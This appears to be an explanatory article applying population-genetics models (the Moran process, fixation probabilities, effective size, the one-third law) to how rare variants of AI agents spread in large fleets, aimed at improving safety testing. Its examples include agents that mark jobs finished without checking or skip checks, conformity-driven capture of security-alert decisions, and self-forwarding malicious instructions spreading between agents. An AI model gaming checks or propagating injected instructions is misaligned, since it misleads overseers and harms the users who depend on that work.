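# Whether small tests predict how rare agent variants spread in large AI fleets

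## Agent fleets, variants and what a small test is asked to predict

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. It can read messages, write code, place orders and keep notes for later. Companies can run many agents at once, and agents that share files, message boards or customers affect one another. A developer who wants to know how thousands of agents will behave together usually has to start by testing a few dozen.

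Suppose a company tests 50 agents working side by side, sees no trouble, and deploys 50,000. If one agent in 10,000 behaves differently from the others, the deployment contains about five such agents, and the test almost certainly contained none. These agents might, for example, have a note in memory that tells them to mark jobs as finished before checking them. If the testers had deliberately included one, it would have made up 2% of the test group, whereas the five make up 0.01% of the deployment. The company must predict from the 50-agent test alone whether those five will disappear, stay rare or multiply until they are common.

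Most of the terms used here come from population genetics and evolutionary game theory. A fleet is a large number of AI agents that run at the same time and can affect or copy one another. A variant is an agent whose model, instructions, memory or behaviour differs from the rest in a way it can pass on, which excludes one-off errors. The resident is the common type around the variant. Invasion is the growth of a variant from one or a few copies to a lasting share of the population, and fixation is when every member is the same type. Population size (N) is the number of agents that interact or compete in a model, test or fleet.

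The concern that AI agents should be tested together is fairly recent. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) objected that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. A system that works as intended on its own may still do harm when it interacts with others, because small errors add up or agents combine their abilities. In one of the report's experiments, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles and then answered factual questions about them. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. That is roughly five points per rewrite, a drop that a check on a single rewrite could easily miss.

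Hammond and colleagues asked for multi-agent evaluations and for studies of how well such evaluations match real deployments. They expected that simulating a large population of the most advanced agents would cost too much, and suggested using smaller, specially trained models instead. This lets a tester keep the population large, but the agents tested are not the ones that will be deployed.

### Four ways to gain share

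Variants most commonly spread because the operator chooses them. A company that runs two versions of an agent will send more work to the one that scores better and retire the other. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal case in which twenty agents, identical except for their instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. A new agent replaced each one that went bankrupt, with instructions reworded from those of one of the five most profitable survivors. In a market that charged agents for every token (a word or piece of a word) they produced, the whole final population descended from one founder in 8 of 10 runs. N matters here because of luck. Chance hardly changes the average score of a version running on a thousand agents, but a version running on one agent may score well only because that week's work was easy.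 A new variant starts on few agents, so luck affects its score in a fleet of any size, and in a small test luck affects the score of every version.

Agents, or the people who run them, can also copy setups from one another. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be either selfish or public-spirited. Each user compared earnings with a random peer, and the better the peer had done, the more likely the user was to switch to the peer's setup. Public-spirited setups ended at 40% of the population when the agents played a public goods game in groups of 4, but at 11% when they played in groups of 64, with 512 users in both cases. A test can therefore get wrong both the number of agents that copy from one another and the number that meet in a single interaction.

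Ideas can spread between agents even when the agents themselves are not copied. In the model in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), whole AI agents multiply when they gain resources. But Chassang reads accounts of the 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as suggesting that ideas spread from agent to agent, helped by message boards and visible successes.

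Conformity can spread a variant that is no more successful than the others, because agents do what they see others do. Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, had twelve agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss security alerts, under instructions that rewarded matching one's partner. The dismissal rates for two alerts differed by 0.043 when an agent judged them alone, but by 0.28 in the group. Spread by conformity depends on the variants' share of what each agent sees. Six agents that always vote to dismiss make up half of a group of twelve, but only about one in 8,300 agents in a well-mixed fleet of 50,000.

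Text can also spread between agents like an infection. A malicious instruction that tells each agent to forward it can spread through contact alone, without a better score or a majority. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and others in which a single doctored image could compromise a simulated network of up to one million agents, in a number of steps that grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of infected agents doubled every round, a fleet of 50 would be infected in about six rounds, and a fleet of 50,000 would take only about ten rounds more.

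Researchers disagree about how far deployed systems already evolve in any of these ways. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels treat "evolvable AI" as a separate kind of risk and distinguish "breeder" settings, where humans control the copying, from open "ecosystems". The philosopher Maarten Boudry agrees that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how near it is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle in *Reply to Boudry*. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but want measurable thresholds for it. An operator who does the copying can count the copies, but in an ecosystem they may go uncounted.

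### The Moran process

The standard model of chance and success in a population of fixed size is the Moran process, which the statistician Patrick Moran introduced into population genetics. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, break each time step into three parts. In terms of agents:

1. Selection: draw one agent at random, with odds proportional to its success.
2. Reproduction: make one identical copy of it.
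3. Replacement: put the copy in the place of an agent drawn at random from the whole population.

N never changes, and the number of variants moves by at most one per step. If i of the N agents are variants with success v, and the others have success r, the number of variants rises by one with probability

[i·v / (i·v + (N − i)·r)] × (N − i)/N

and falls by one with probability

[(N − i)·r / (i·v + (N − i)·r)] × i/N.

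In both expressions the first factor is the chance of copying the one type, and the second is the chance of replacing the other.

A single variant with a 10% advantage (v = 1.1, r = 1) among 49 residents has a 2.15% chance of gaining a second copy in any given step and a 1.96% chance of vanishing. In the remaining 96% of steps, nothing changes. The ratio of the two chances is v/r for any N, so the variant disappears before it gains a second copy in almost 48% of cases, both in a test of 50 and in a fleet of 50,000.

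An agent's success may also depend on which other agents it meets. Game theorists then set success to 1 − w + w × payoff. The payoff is the agent's average return from its interactions, and w is the selection strength, which sets how strongly differences in payoff affect which agents the process copies. At w = 0, payoffs have no effect, and a single copy takes over by chance with probability 1/N, the neutral benchmark. The process creates no new variants, so it can end only in fixation or loss.

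*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses the Moran process to test whether aggressive, cooperative or neutral agents take over a population of only 12 language-model agents. The rarest a type can be in a population that size is one agent in 12, or about 8%.

### The replicator equation

As N grows, the random jolts average out and the variant's share, x, follows a smooth curve. For two types the curve obeys the replicator equation:

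dx/dt = x(1 − x)(v − r)

Here v and r may change with x. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, derives the equation by letting a small fraction ε of a very large population play during each short interval ε and reproduce in proportion to payoff, then shrinking ε to zero. The factor x(1 − x) is small when either type is rare, because growth needs variants to copy and residents to replace. The variant's share grows when v is greater than r and shrinks when v is less than r. With v − r fixed at 0.1, a variant that starts at 0.01% passes 50% after about 92 units of time, and under the equation it cannot die out on the way.

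Traulsen and colleagues derived the equation from step-by-step processes and found that the random part of the motion shrinks as 1/√N, so it is about 32 times weaker at 50,000 agents than at 50. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) shows the effect in simulations that start with 20% of a favoured type. Repeated runs soon scatter widely at N = 100 but stay close together at N = 10,000. The paper's criterion for weak selection is the product of N and w. With w = 0.001, the product is 0.05 in a test of 50 agents and 50 in a fleet of 50,000. A harmful variant would then be almost as likely as a neutral one to take over the test, but would have practically no chance of taking over the fleet.

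The exact copying rule also matters. When agents compare themselves in pairs, the large-N limit is the equation above; under the Moran process, it is a version of that equation divided by the population's average success. In a single population this changes only the speed, but in two populations that respond to each other it can change more than that. Traulsen and colleagues simulated such a game under the Moran process and found a critical size below which the mixture of types drifted towards uniformity and above which it held. A test below that size would have wrongly predicted that a population above it would lose its mixture.

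Even for a single population, finite and infinite models can disagree. Chalub and Souza (2025), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, proved that some stable mixtures in the infinite-population replicator equation have no metastable counterpart in the finite-population Moran process, however large the population is. A metastable state is one that lasts very long although another state is favoured. Miękisz reviews games in which players occasionally make random mistakes and the population switches twice between its two equilibria as the number of players rises.

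Researchers also apply the equation to AI agents. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) uses it to study which strategies written by language models survive in the long run. Chassang tried both approaches on a simulated farming economy in which agents trade and decide how much to share with humans. Under replicator dynamics, one strict norm resists rare invaders. It requires agents to share and to trade only with agents that are equally strict. In simulations with language-model agents, the norm lasted longer than simple altruism but then collapsed steeply. A finite-population analysis with continuing mutation explains the collapse. Once strict agents are a minority, they do very badly because they refuse to trade with most other agents.

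A fleet of 50,000 agents is large enough for the replicator equation to describe a variant that has become common. While the variant has only five copies, the Moran process is a better model because it accounts for chance.

### Four different forecasts

The question "will it spread?" combines several questions, and a test that answers one correctly may still be wrong about another. One is whether a variant appears at all. In the opening example, the 50-agent test had about a 0.5% chance of containing at least one. Testers who plant a variant can study what happens next, but they don't learn how often the fleet will produce one on its own.

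A small test may also be asked to predict the variant's chance of taking hold. Each run shows only whether the variant took hold, so estimating the chance requires many runs. If the chance were 2%, about four out of five sets of ten runs would show no case of the variant taking hold.

Whether a test shows a takeover also depends on how long it runs. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral market that replaced two randomly chosen agents each round regardless of their earnings, and no founder's line took over in any of ten runs. But each run had only 50 replacements, and chance alone takes several hundred on average to reduce a population of twenty to a single line. Traulsen and Hauert note that in games where two types do best as a mixture, the time to fixation grows exponentially with population size. In such games, a takeover that a small test shows within days may never happen in a fleet.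 A short test can also miss a takeover that a longer one would show. Magistrali and Shani counted a group as captured when at least 75% of its honest agents chose to dismiss for three rounds in a row. With six committed agents among twelve, and with honest agents able to read one another's reasons, four runs of twenty rounds produced no capture, while runs of sixty rounds did.

The last quantity to predict is the final share of the variant, or of the behaviour it promotes. Willis and colleagues let new setups keep appearing at a low rate, so no setup took over permanently. They ran the population for 2,000 generations and averaged the shares over the last hundred. Such an average may carry over to a larger population better than a count of dramatic events such as capture. Magistrali and Shani measured how their agents responded to one another in groups of twelve, and used this to predict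 average dismissal rates in attacked groups of 24 and 48. Capture depends more on group size. With six honest agents, it requires only five of them to dismiss in three consecutive rounds, which can happen by chance even when the average dismissal rate is well below 75%. With thousands of honest agents deciding largely independently, chance alone would almost never produce capture at such an average.

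## The chance that one copy with a fixed advantage takes over

The chance that one copy of a variant takes over has an exact formula if the variant's advantage stays the same however common it becomes. For instance, an agent that completes 1% more jobs than the others may keep that lead whether the fleet contains one such agent or thousands. Variants whose success changes with their share of the fleet need separate treatment. The formula depends only on the population size, N, and the variant's success divided by the residents' success, r. An r of 1.01 means a 1% advantage, and an r of 0.99 means a 1% disadvantage.

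### Deriving the formula

Chakraborty (2026), in *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics*, derives the formula by looking one step ahead in the Moran process. Let φ(i) be the chance that i copies of the variant eventually become the whole population. Then φ(0) = 0, because a lost variant never returns, and φ(N) = 1. For any number in between, the next step adds a copy with probability b, removes one with probability d, or changes nothing. The chance of takeover before the step must equal the average chance after it:

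φ(i) = b·φ(i + 1) + d·φ(i − 1) + (1 − b − d)·φ(i)

Rearranging gives

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = (d/b) × [φ(i) − φ(i − 1)]

Both b and d change with i, but their ratio does not: d/b is always 1/r. Each extra copy therefore raises the chance of takeover by 1/r times as much as the copy before it. The first copy contributes φ(1), the second φ(1)/r, the third φ(1)/r², and so on up to the Nth. All the contributions together must come to 1:

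φ(1) × (1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1)) = 1

The bracket is a geometric series with the sum (1 − r^(−N))/(1 − 1/r), so

φ(1) = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^(−N))

If r = 1, every term in the bracket is 1, so the sum is N and φ(1) is 1/N, the neutral benchmark. The same result follows without algebra, because one agent's line must eventually take over, and if no agent has an advantage, each of the N has the same chance.

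For i copies, the numerator becomes 1 − r^(−i). The five variants in the fleet of 50,000 would together have a 38% chance of taking over if their advantage were 10%, or 4.9% if it were 1%.

Traulsen and Hauert show that the formula also holds when agents compare payoffs in pairs and imitate each other, instead of being copied by an operator. Their result uses a common rule in which the chance of switching rises along an S-shaped curve with the payoff difference. The formula applies only when two types compete. Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies*, note that there is no such explicit formula for three or more types whose success depends on the mix. For three types, a tester would have to solve one equation for each possible mix, or about 1,300 equations for 50 agents and 1.25 billion for 50,000.

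### Why N times the advantage matters

Let s be the advantage, r − 1. When s is small, r^(−N) is close to e^(−Ns), so the population size enters the formula almost entirely through the product Ns.

The reason is that chance and selection work at different speeds. In a population of N agents, a generation is N copying steps, enough to replace each agent once on average. A variant that spreads from one copy to the whole population by chance alone takes about N generations. Over that time, a steady advantage s multiplies the ratio of variants to residents by about e^(Ns). For a 1% advantage among 50 agents, the factor is about 1.6, which chance can easily cancel. Among 50,000 agents, it is e^500, a number with 218 digits.

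If Ns is well below 1, the chance of takeover is roughly 1/N + s/2, the neutral benchmark plus a small correction. If Ns is well above 1, the chance is roughly s, and making the population larger no longer changes it. For a disadvantage, the chance falls exponentially as N grows. The formula gives these values for a single copy:

| Population size | Neutral | 1% advantage | 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
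| 10 | 0.1 | 0.1045 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0157 | 0.0058 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0099 | 0.0000004 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | below 10^(−45) |

In a population of N agents, selection begins to outweigh chance at an advantage of about 1/N, which is 2% in a test of 50 agents and 0.002% in a fleet of 50,000. Chance would largely hide any advantage between those figures in the test, even though selection would act on it in the fleet.

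### Missed advantages and lucky losers

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 separate tests, each with one variant among nine residents. The tester should expect about 105 takeovers if the variant has a 1% advantage, 100 if it is neutral and 96 if it has a 1% disadvantage. Luck typically moves the count by nine or ten either way, so the tester could not tell from the results which kind of variant it was.

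If 1,000 single copies, each with a 1% advantage, appeared one after another in a fleet of 10,000, about ten would take over. A thousand neutral copies would probably produce no takeovers. If the advantage comes from something harmful, such as skipping checks to finish more jobs, its effect looks like noise in the small test, but in the fleet each new copy is about 99 times as likely to take over as a neutral one.

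Small tests also overstate the chance that a variant worse than the residents takes over. Such a variant takes over in almost one in ten of the ten-agent tests, but in a fleet of 1,000 the same variant would do so about four times in ten million. A developer who saw one of these takeovers in a test might spend weeks defending against a variant that would almost certainly die out in the fleet, or might mistake it for an improvement and adopt it.

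Small tests are much more reliable when the advantage is large. A variant with a 10% advantage takes over a test of 50 with probability 9.2% and a fleet of 50,000 with probability 9.1%. The test figure is also far above the test's neutral benchmark of 2%.

### How many runs a test would need

More runs can in principle reveal a small advantage. A formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives the number of runs n needed to tell a probability p₁ from a benchmark p₀:

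n = [(1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). For ten agents and a 1% advantage, p₀ is 0.1 and p₁ is 0.1045. The top of the fraction is then about 0.845 and the bottom is 0.0045. Dividing them gives about 188, and squaring that gives about 35,000 runs.

By the same formula, a test of 50 agents needs about 6,000 runs and a test of 100 needs about 2,800. But each run takes longer in a larger group. For a neutral variant, Chakraborty gives the average time until takeover or loss as N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) copying steps, which is 28 steps for ten agents, 224 for 50 and 518 for 100. The total is roughly 1.0 million steps for ten agents, 1.3 million for 50 and 1.4 million for 100, so a larger test group reduces the number of runs but not the total number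 of steps.

Biologists can run so many repeats because their simulated organisms take very little computation. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* reports 200,000 repeats for each point on one graph of takeover probabilities. Experiments with language-model agents use far fewer repeats. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each of their markets ten times.

Measuring the advantage directly takes much less testing than waiting for takeovers. Suppose the operator copies agents in proportion to the share of jobs they complete, and residents are known from long use to complete 90%. A variant with a 1% relative advantage would complete 90.9%, and by the NIST formula, detecting that difference takes about 8,500 jobs. Fifty copies of the variant could run 170 jobs each. Once the tester has an estimate of r, the fixation formula gives the chance of takeover for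 a fleet of any size. This works only if the advantage is the same in the fleet as in the test.

### How long a takeover takes

Most variants that start as one copy disappear quickly, so the average time to takeover or loss is short even in a large fleet. For a neutral variant, it is between four and five generations in a test of 50 agents and about 11 in a fleet of 50,000.

The few variants that take over need much longer. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, show that a neutral variant that takes over a population of N agents needs N(N − 1) copying steps on average, or N − 1 generations. If an operator replaces each agent about once a day, that is 49 days in a test of 50 agents and about 137 years in a fleet of 50,000. Chance alone would therefore almost never complete a takeover in the larger fleet.

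With a fixed advantage, the number of steps to takeover grows in proportion to N ln N instead of N², so the number of generations grows only with the logarithm of N. For a 10% advantage, Antal and Scheuring's exact expression gives about 39 generations in a test of 50 agents and about 189 in a fleet of 50,000. The takeover lasts only about five times as long in a fleet a thousand times larger. For a 1% advantage, a takeover in the fleet takes about 1,360 generations.

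If each agent is replaced once a day on average, a fleet could look stable during three months of monitoring while a variant with a 10% advantage was still on its way to taking over.

The speed of a takeover does not show whether the variant was better. Antal and Scheuring proved that a single copy of either of two types, starting among copies of the other, needs the same average time to take over if it succeeds. The better type takes over far more often. The worse type can do so only through a run of luck, and selection usually wipes out its slow attempts. In a test of 50 with two types whose success differs by 10%, a takeover by either type would last about 39 generations on average. Traulsen and Hauert add that takeover times usually vary widely from run to run, so the length of one takeover is weak evidence of anything.

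### When a large fleet drifts like a small one

The formula assumes that the operator replaces one agent at a time. Real operators may replace many at once, for example when they roll out an update. Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, studied a population in which a fraction ρ of the members is replaced at every step. In a large population, a single copy with a small advantage s then takes over with probability

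2s / (2 − ρ)

A single copy with a fixed advantage s has a chance of about s of taking over in the Moran process, which replaces one agent at a time. The chance is about 2s in the Wright-Fisher model, the other standard model of population genetics, which replaces the whole population at once. It is lower in the Moran process because some agents last much longer than others and so have more chances to leave copies, which doubles the random drift per generation. Alexandre and colleagues checked the result with ten million simulated runs of a population of 1,000. A test that replaces agents one at a time could therefore understate by half the chance that a slightly better variant takes over a fleet that its operator rebuilds all at once.

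Which agents get copied can matter far more than how many the operator replaces at a time. Population geneticists describe this with the effective population size, Nₑ, the size of a Wright-Fisher population that would drift as strongly as the real one. Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1931 and, according to *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, already recognised that unequal numbers of offspring could make Nₑ far smaller than the actual population.

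Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, extended the concept to behaviour that individuals copy from one another. For a population of constant size, they use

Nₑ = (N − 1) / σ²

where σ² is the variance in the number of copies that each individual leaves in the next generation. If only R randomly chosen individuals serve as models for everyone else, Nₑ is simply R.

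Suppose an operator of 50,000 agents picks 20 at random each week and rebuilds the whole fleet from them, making slightly more copies of the better ones. The fleet then drifts like a population of 20. A single copy of a variant has a 1 in 2,500 chance of being among the 20, and whether it then takes over depends mostly on luck. With a 1% advantage, its overall chance of taking over is about 2.4 in 100,000, compared with 2.0 for a neutral variant and 1.6 for one with a 1% disadvantage. If the operator instead made the new copies from all 50,000 agents, the advantaged variant's chance would be about 2%, almost a thousand times that of a neutral variant.

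For such a fleet, a test of 20 agents rebuilt in the same way would be a good guide to how much an advantage helps. Even with 50,000 agents running, the fleet would not necessarily weed out slightly worse variants reliably. Choosing the 20 highest scorers would not necessarily solve this, because drift remains strong to the extent that luck decides the ranking.

Less extreme schemes also have this effect. *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation* gives an example in which ten parents leave 75 offspring between them. The effective size is about 10 if half the parents have ten offspring each and half have five, but only 1.8 if one parent has 50 and another has 25. For a large population in which selection still outweighs drift, *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a rule of thumb that the chance of takeover is 2s/σ², where s is the advantage and σ² is the variance in copies per agent.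 With a 1% advantage, a single copy has a 0.2% chance of taking over if the variance is 10, compared with 2% if it is 1.

Past crashes also lower the effective size. Deffner and colleagues describe a population of 1,000 that had shrunk to ten individuals ten generations earlier. Its effective size is about 92, whereas a population that has held steady at 500 has an effective size of 500. Restoring a fleet from a handful of surviving agents after an outage would lower its effective size in the same way.

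Different traits in one population can have different effective sizes, because each may spread by its own route. An operator might copy every agent's instructions from one master file while the agents pick up working habits from thousands of peers. The effective size would then be 1 for the instructions and possibly thousands for the habits. A change to the master file would reach the whole fleet at the next update whether or not it improved anything, while a new habit would have to spread between agents. To find either effective size, the operator needs a record of which agents were copied and how often, not just the number of running agents.

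## When a variant's success depends on how common it is

The advantage of many variants depends on how common they are. An agent that writes its notes in a new format gains nothing while no other agent can read them, but it may outperform the rest once many agents use the format. An agent that skips checks may do well among careful agents but badly among others that skip checks. Whether such a variant takes over depends on how well it does at every share of the population it passes through as it spreads. Selection can favour a variant in a small population and oppose the same variant in a larger one.

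### Dominance, coexistence and coordination

Game theorists describe the simplest case with four payoffs:

| | On meeting a variant | On meeting a resident |
|---|---|---|
| A variant earns | a | b |
| A resident earns | c | d |

If agents meet at random in a large population and variants make up a share x of it, a variant earns ax + b(1 − x) on average and a resident earns cx + d(1 − x). The two averages are equal at the share

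x* = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d)

if this lies between 0 and 1. If it does not, one type earns more at every share, which game theorists call dominance. A variant dominates if a > c and b > d, and the replicator equation then takes it from any starting share to 100%.

In a coexistence game, each type does better than the other when it is rare (b > d and a < c). The shares then settle at x* and return there after a disturbance. The agent that skips checks could fit this pattern, since it benefits from the checks that others still make.

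In a coordination game, each type does better when it is common (a > c and b < d). The variant gains share above the threshold frequency x* and loses share below it. Suppose two agents that both use the new note format earn 0.8 from working together, two that both use the old format earn 0.2, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. The threshold is then 0.2/(0.8 + 0.2), or 20%. If a tester gave the new format to 25 of 50 agents, those 25 would earn about four times as much as the others, but five such agents in a fleet of 50,000 would earn almost nothing.

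Payoffs in a small group can be misleading because no agent meets itself. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) gives an example in which a variant earns 3.1 against another variant and 1.02 against a resident, while a resident earns 3 against a variant and 1 against another resident. In a large population, the variant earns more than the residents however common it is. In a group of 50, a single variant meets only residents and earns 1.02. Each resident meets the variant in one of its 49 encounters, which raises its average payoff to 1.04. The variant therefore starts at a disadvantage, and its chance of taking over is below the neutral benchmark. A single variant earns more than the residents only in populations of 102 or more.

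### The general fixation formula

For a fixed advantage, each extra copy raised the chance of takeover by the same factor, 1/r, relative to the copy before it. When success depends on the share, the factor changes from copy to copy. Let γ(j) be the chance of losing a copy divided by the chance of gaining one when there are j variants. The same derivation then gives

φ(1) = 1 / [1 + γ(1) + γ(1)γ(2) + … + γ(1)γ(2)⋯γ(N − 1)]

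If every γ(j) equals 1/r, the formula reduces to the earlier one. Under the Moran process, γ(j) is the residents' success divided by the variants' success when there are j variants. Under pairwise imitation with the S-shaped rule, Traulsen and Hauert show that γ(j) = e^(−w × payoff difference), where the payoff difference is the variants' average payoff minus the residents'. Each product in the formula is then e raised to −w times a sum of payoff differences, which makes the formula easy to evaluate for any strength of selection.

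While the variant does worse than the residents, γ(j) is above 1 and each product is larger than the last. Once the variant does better, the products shrink. In a coordination game, they peak at the threshold, which the variant must reach by luck. A higher peak means a smaller chance of takeover.

### Why small populations lose mixtures that large ones keep

In the replicator equation, both types in a coexistence game persist for ever. In a finite population without new variants, chance eventually removes one of them. For this to happen, the number of variants must drift from x*N to zero or N while selection pushes it back towards x*N. Doubling N doubles the number of copies that must be lost or gained against this push, and the odds against each step multiply, so the average time until one type is lost grows exponentially with N.

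Suppose the stable mixture in a fleet of N agents is half and half, and the natural logarithm of the odds that a variant gains rather than loses a copy is 0.4 × (0.5 − x), where x is the variant's share of the fleet. A rare variant is about 22% more likely to gain a copy than to lose one. The log-odds add up to 0.05N between a share of zero and one half, so the time until one type is lost grows roughly in proportion to e^(0.05N). That factor is about 12 for 50 agents, 150 for 100 and 5 × 10²¹ for 1,000.

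The fixation probability is a poor guide to coexistence games in large fleets. A variant that skips checks could settle at 30% of a fleet and stay there without coming close to taking over. A tester learns more by measuring the share at which the variant stops outperforming the residents, for example by testing groups that contain different shares of the variant.

If chance removes one type, which one it removes depends on the mixture. Chalub and Souza (2014), in *Fixation in large populations*, found that under weak selection the two types have nearly equal chances of surviving only if x* lies in a narrow band around one half. Outside that band, the type with the larger share of the mixture almost always survives. Under stronger selection this can fail. In some of their example games, a type that makes up nearly all of the stable mixture is still almost certain to die out eventually.

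### The one-third law

In a coordination game, selection works against a variant until its share of the population passes a threshold, so a single copy starts at a disadvantage. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, 2004) showed that this copy can still be more likely to take over than a neutral variant. If selection is weak enough and the population is not tiny, this is true whenever the threshold is below one third.

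The number comes from the fixation formula. Under weak selection, each γ(j) is close to 1 − s(j), where s(j) is the selection strength times the payoff difference with j variants present. To a first approximation, the formula becomes

φ(1) ≈ 1/N + (1/N²) × [(N − 1)s(1) + (N − 2)s(2) + … + s(N − 1)]

The payoff difference with j variants has weight N − j, because γ(j) appears in N − j of the products, so differences at low shares count most. The average of the variant's share under these weights is one third. Since the payoff difference is linear in the share, the sum is positive exactly when the difference at a share of one third is positive. Traulsen and Hauert express the same fact by noting that an invader on its way to takeover meets its own type in one third of its encounters on average.

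In a fleet of 50,000, a variant with a threshold of 30% would do worse than the residents until 15,000 agents had adopted it. By the one-third law, it would still be more likely than a neutral variant to take over, provided selection were weak enough.

For a population of a given size, Nowak and colleagues replace the one-third condition with an exact one, again for weak selection:

a(N − 2) + b(2N − 1) > c(N + 1) + d(2N − 4)

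With two agents, this condition reduces to b > c, meaning the variant must earn more than the resident when the two meet. As N grows, the condition approaches a + 2b > c + 2d, which for a coordination game is the same as x* < 1/3.

Takeovers can also go the other way, with a single resident-type agent taking over a population of variants. Which of the two takeovers is more likely depends on risk dominance. In a coordination game, the risk-dominant type is the one that gains share from the larger range of starting points. The variant is risk-dominant if a + b > c + d, or equivalently if x* is below one half. For large populations under weak selection, Traulsen and Hauert distinguish four ranges:

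| Threshold x* | Variant takes over residents | Resident type takes over variants | More likely of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | more often than neutral | less often than neutral | variant's takeover |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | less often than neutral | less often than neutral | variant's takeover |
| 1/2 to 2/3 | less often than neutral | less often than neutral | resident type's takeover |
| Above 2/3 | less often than neutral | more often than neutral | resident type's takeover |

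Between one third and two thirds, selection protects whichever type is already common. Two companies that started with different conventions could then each find their own convention stable.

### Which copying rules obey the law

The one-third law also holds outside the Moran process. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) proves it for all pairwise imitation rules that meet two conditions. Agents must sometimes switch even when payoffs are equal, and a small payoff difference must change the chance of switching in proportion to its size. The paper also cites a proof by Sabin Lessard and Véronique Ladret that covers most standard models in population genetics, as long as reproductive success does not differ too much between individuals. That proof would not cover a fleet if its operator refilled a large part of it from a single agent.

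Wu and colleagues also constructed rules that break the one-third law. In one, the chance of switching depends on the cube of the payoff difference, so agents hardly react to small differences but react sharply to large ones. An operator who ignores gaps of a percent or two on a dashboard but quickly replaces agents that fall far behind would be following a similar rule. Under this rule, the term proportional to the payoff difference is zero, and one third no longer has any special significance in most games.

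Huang, Chen and Wang (2018) showed in *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* that both the one-third law and the risk-dominance condition reverse if a higher payoff makes an agent less likely to be copied. This might happen if agents earn more by taking on long jobs, but the operator copies the agents with the shortest running times.

The standard definition of evolutionary stability assumes an infinite population and depends only on whether a rare variant does worse than the residents. In a finite population, a variant can start at a disadvantage and still be favoured to take over, so Nowak and colleagues proposed a stricter definition. Under their definition, a resident type is stable in a population of size N only if a single variant does worse than the residents and has a chance below 1/N of taking over.

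Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations using infinite population models*, proved that no population size is large enough to make the second condition unnecessary. They studied games in which members of a group give up some of their own payoff to contribute to a shared benefit. For every population size, they found payoffs for which selection opposes a slightly different contribution while it is rare but favours its takeover.

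Such cases become rarer as the population grows. For one to occur in groups of n agents from a population of N, one ratio in the payoffs must fall within a window of relative width 2(n − 1)/N. For groups of five, that is 16% in a population of 50 and 0.016% in a population of 50,000. But Molina and Earn also found games in which the winning type depends on the copying process no matter how large the population is. The payoffs and the fleet size would not be enough to predict the outcome of such a game.

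### One game at four sizes

*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* reports that results for weak selection do not generally carry over to stronger selection in finite populations. The same problem arises if selection stays equally strong while the population grows.

Take the note-format game with a selection strength of 0.1 and pairwise imitation. With a share x of variants, the log-odds of gaining rather than losing a copy are then 0.1 × (x − 0.2), ignoring the small correction for agents not meeting themselves. A single copy is about 2% less likely to gain a second copy than to disappear. Its threshold of 20% is well below one third, so the one-third law predicts that it will take over more often than a neutral variant. The general formula gives these values:

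| Population size | Chance of takeover | Relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.6% | 1.28 |
| 100 | 1.4% | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.056% | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 2.6 × 10^(−12) | 0.000000026 |

The variant's chance of taking over, relative to a neutral variant's, rises to almost 1.5 between 150 and 200 agents, falls to 1 at about 600 and then drops steeply. Tests of 50 or 100 agents would correctly show that selection favours the variant at those sizes, but in a fleet of 10,000, a neutral variant would be almost 40 million times as likely to take over. With 50 agents, it would take more than 5,000 runs to distinguish the variant's 2.6% chance from the neutral 2%, and the result would still wrongly suggest that selection favours the variant in the larger fleet.

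The reversal occurs because the total selection against the variant below the threshold grows with population size. Adding up the log-odds against the variant from zero to the threshold gives 0.002N, where N is the number of agents. This sum is 0.2 for 100 agents, 2 for 1,000 and 20 for 10,000. The largest product in the formula is e raised to this sum, or about 1.2, 7 and 500 million, respectively. Selection helps the variant beyond the threshold. Luck can easily carry it that far in a population of 100, but practically never in a population of 10,000.

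Taylor and colleagues found a similar reversal in the Moran process. With a = 2.9, b = 1.8, c = 2.2 and d = 2, the threshold is 2/9, or about 22%. The variant takes over more often than a neutral one only in populations of 10 to 76 agents. That range includes a test of 50 agents but excludes practically any large fleet.

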